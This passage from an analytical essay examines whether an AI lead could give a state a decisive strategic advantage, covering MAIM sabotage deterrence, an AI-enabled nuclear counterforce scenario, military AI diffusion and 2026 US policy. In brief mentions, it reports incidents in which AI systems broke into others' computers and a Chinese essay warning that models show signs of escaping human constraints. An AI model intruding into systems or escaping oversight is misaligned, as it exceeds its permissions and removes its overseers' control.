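Katzke and Futerman hoped that states could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That now looks doubtful, because the strongest models come from companies that sell AI to the public and train new models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they would find it much harder to tell whether those chips were being used to serve customers or to improve the next model. The size of the projects would still help the inspectors.

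### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, thought rivals would not sit and watch. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They distinguished two kinds of advantage that AI might bring:

- With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear deterrent would still work.
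- With a "strategic monopoly", it could cancel the deterrent as well. Sensors might make the ocean transparent and reveal submarines, or missile defences might stop any retaliation.

The second is close to a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and his colleagues argued that a state trying for it would threaten everyone else whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the attempt, first by hacking to disrupt training runs and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can still devastate the other after a first strike. In their view, MAIM already describes the relationship between the United States and China. To keep it stable, they recommended that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, give others some view into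 their data centres, and build those centres away from cities.

One precedent cited for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the American discussion in the early 1960s of crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. These cases show that governments consider preventive attacks on nuclear programmes and sometimes carry them out against weaker states. MAIM, by contrast, requires nuclear powers to threaten each other credibly.

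Several critics doubted the analogy between MAIM and MAD. In March 2025 three analysts at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American armed forces, objected that the two situations were quite different. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that states could neither see rivals' progress clearly enough nor be confident that sabotage would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a country with missiles hidden at sea can wait until after the attack to respond. Sabotage, however, is useful only before the rival's project succeeds, so a government that is unsure how close the rival has come will be under pressure to act early.

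Governments would often be unsure how close a rival was to a decisive advantage. An intelligence explosion could run on chips a company already has, without new buildings that satellites could photograph. Anyone who judged OpenAI or Anthropic by their released models would also be out of date. Damage to a data centre may delay a project only briefly if copies of the model exist elsewhere, and a state that expects sabotage has a reason to bury and disperse its computers.

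One defence of MAIM is that vague threats sometimes work. For decades the United States has declined to say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, and the uncertainty may discourage an attack. States might also sabotage AI projects in small ways that nobody has to acknowledge. Such sabotage is plausible because it carries little risk, but for the same reason it might only slow a determined project.

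Sabotage also depends on what governments believe. A state convinced that its rival is about to gain a strategic monopoly has the same reason to attack whether or not a monopoly was ever possible. Publicising the claim that a few months' lead will be decisive may therefore make attacks more likely.

### A definition that includes the will to act

Bostrom separated having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale thinks the two belong together, since a weapon that its owner would never use is hardly decisive. In his definition, an actor has the advantage if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

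The same weapon can then be decisive for one owner and useless to another. Pimpale gives the example of an engineered disease that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a few who are immune. A terrorist group might accept that outcome, but a democracy would not. By this test, the United States did not have a decisive advantage in the early Cold War, even if it had enough bombs, because its leaders found the consequences unacceptable. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower, who said of such a war, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

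The definition is looser than Bostrom's in another respect, because the holder only has to stop its rivals' technology, not govern them. A treaty that created one international AI project and severely punished countries that left it would give the project's leaders a decisive advantage without violence.

Including the will to act makes it easier to judge which scenarios are realistic. It is less helpful to a government trying to protect itself, which has to plan against a rival's ability to disarm it, because that ability takes years to build, while a new president or a sudden crisis can quickly change the rival's willingness to use it.

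### Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

Deterrence requires leaders who would retaliate, weapons that survive the first strike, and damage that the attacker cares about. An advantage has to remove at least one of these to be decisive. Pimpale examined the most obvious way, a strike that destroys almost all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. He notes that a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

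Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, when AI does most programming and routine office work but is not necessarily superintelligent. Only the United States and China could attempt a counterforce strike. It would work best without warning, because in peacetime most nuclear weapons are in places the enemy knows about: silos, bomber bases, garrisons for mobile launchers and submarine ports. The attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before anyone could order retaliation. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and he estimates leaders would need more than 15 to assess the attack and respond.

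More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale thinks this would make the strike easier for a government to contemplate.

Some weapons would probably survive, so Pimpale considers missile defence the key to the plan. The United States now has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. He thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

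A missile defense needs enough interceptors, but adding more doesn't protect against a flaw they all share. Suppose 100 warheads survive the first strike, roughly what one American missile submarine carries. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success, independent of the others, firing ten at each warhead, or 1,000 in all, gives a 97 percent chance of stopping every warhead. But interceptors of the same design tend to fail for the same reasons. A decoy that fools one will probably fool the other nine, and nobody can test the system against a real attack. If there is a one in ten chance of a flaw that affects them all, the attacker must accept that chance of losing several cities, however many interceptors it builds.

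A build-up on this scale would also make a surprise attack hard to achieve. A rival that saw thousands of interceptors going up would send more submarines to sea and move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, making them harder to destroy. The attacker could build openly and hope the rival gives in without a fight, but that would give the rival time to prepare. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as something harmless, such as space data centres, though espionage could expose the scheme at any point.

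Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Long before then, a follower seven months behind would have AI as good as the leader's was at the start, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale argues that the leader's AI would still be better, letting it respond to each countermeasure faster than the follower could invent new ones. He also expects leads to lengthen once governments treat AI research as a state secret. Both are possible, but neither has happened, and he acknowledges that once AI is good enough, the speed of physical experiments will limit development. His analysis makes a disarming strike seem much more plausible than Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones do, but it also suggests a contest too slow for a few months to decide.

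### Wonder weapons and ordinary armies

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as one of five problems that AGI could pose for national security. Their examples included a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not respond in kind. They took the possibility seriously, but pointed out that new technology has rarely produced weapons with immediate, decisive effects, nuclear weapons being an exception. They also argued that an institution's culture and procedures usually matter more than being first to a new technology.

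Evidence from 2026 supports them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's plans for AI and forces that can use it. Rivals may not have to wait for the military to overcome these bottlenecks. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries can learn from the public models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaking into the systems themselves.

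Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, June 2026) that American technological dominance was fading. The United States had led the world in stealth and precision weapons, but it would have no such lead in drones and AI. He described the AI race with China as essentially tied, because Chinese models were only a few months behind and the Chinese armed forces would soon have whatever the Americans had.

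Like Ding, Scharre thought that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, then fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Scharre also cited Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years. By the table above, a seven-month lead at ten times the normal speed of progress would be about twice that average, which is useful but much smaller than the gap in the Gulf War.

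Scharre's main example was the American campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026 and lasted 39 days. American forces used language models to choose targets and plan strikes, probably for the first time on that scale, and struck more than 13,000 times. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in return, and damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft. When he wrote, the Iranian government was still in power and still controlled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Defenders used Patriot missiles costing about $4 million each to shoot down Iranian drones costing perhaps $35,000. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, likewise concluded that strategic air power had failed again, even with AI.

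Iran has a far weaker economy than the United States and no nuclear weapons. If a large lead in conventional and AI technology did not force Iran to give in, a lead of months over China seems unlikely to do more. But the AI in this war helps people plan, and the US military is short of cheap weapons. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army was buying 50,000. Aschenbrenner's case is about AI that designs weapons and runs factories, which would remove the shortage that Scharre describes. It is still unknown whether one country's AI can do that before a rival's does, and armed forces would also have to buy what it designed.

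### Policy in late 2026

Governments have not settled on either view. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies would mostly police themselves. The accord followed a series of incidents in which the companies' own systems broke into other people's computers, which made it harder to assume that the winner would control its AI. The accord refers only vaguely to laws that might follow, and Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start".

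The same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner used the word for machines far beyond human ability, but in an American government document it can now mean any chatbot, so officials who promise that the country will lead in super intelligence are not necessarily predicting a decisive advantage.

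In November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A single essay does not establish government policy, but it is relevant to the argument about racing. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, they have more reason to value mutual restraint, as Katzke and Futerman hoped, but if they also expect an intelligence explosion, they have more reason to fear an American one.

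The United States has both loosened and tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips. In January 2026, according to Scharre, the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though none had arrived by April. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,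 with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The November rule and the approval of the H200 sales together fit Scharre's more modest aim of lengthening a lead. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide the future would probably not have approved the sales, and one that thought leads were worthless would not have bothered with the rule. Scharre hoped that tighter controls and restricted releases might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, giving the armed forces time to learn to use AI and security experts time to repair software. Even 18 months is shorter than the two to five years that Pimpale thought a country would need to prepare a disarming strike.
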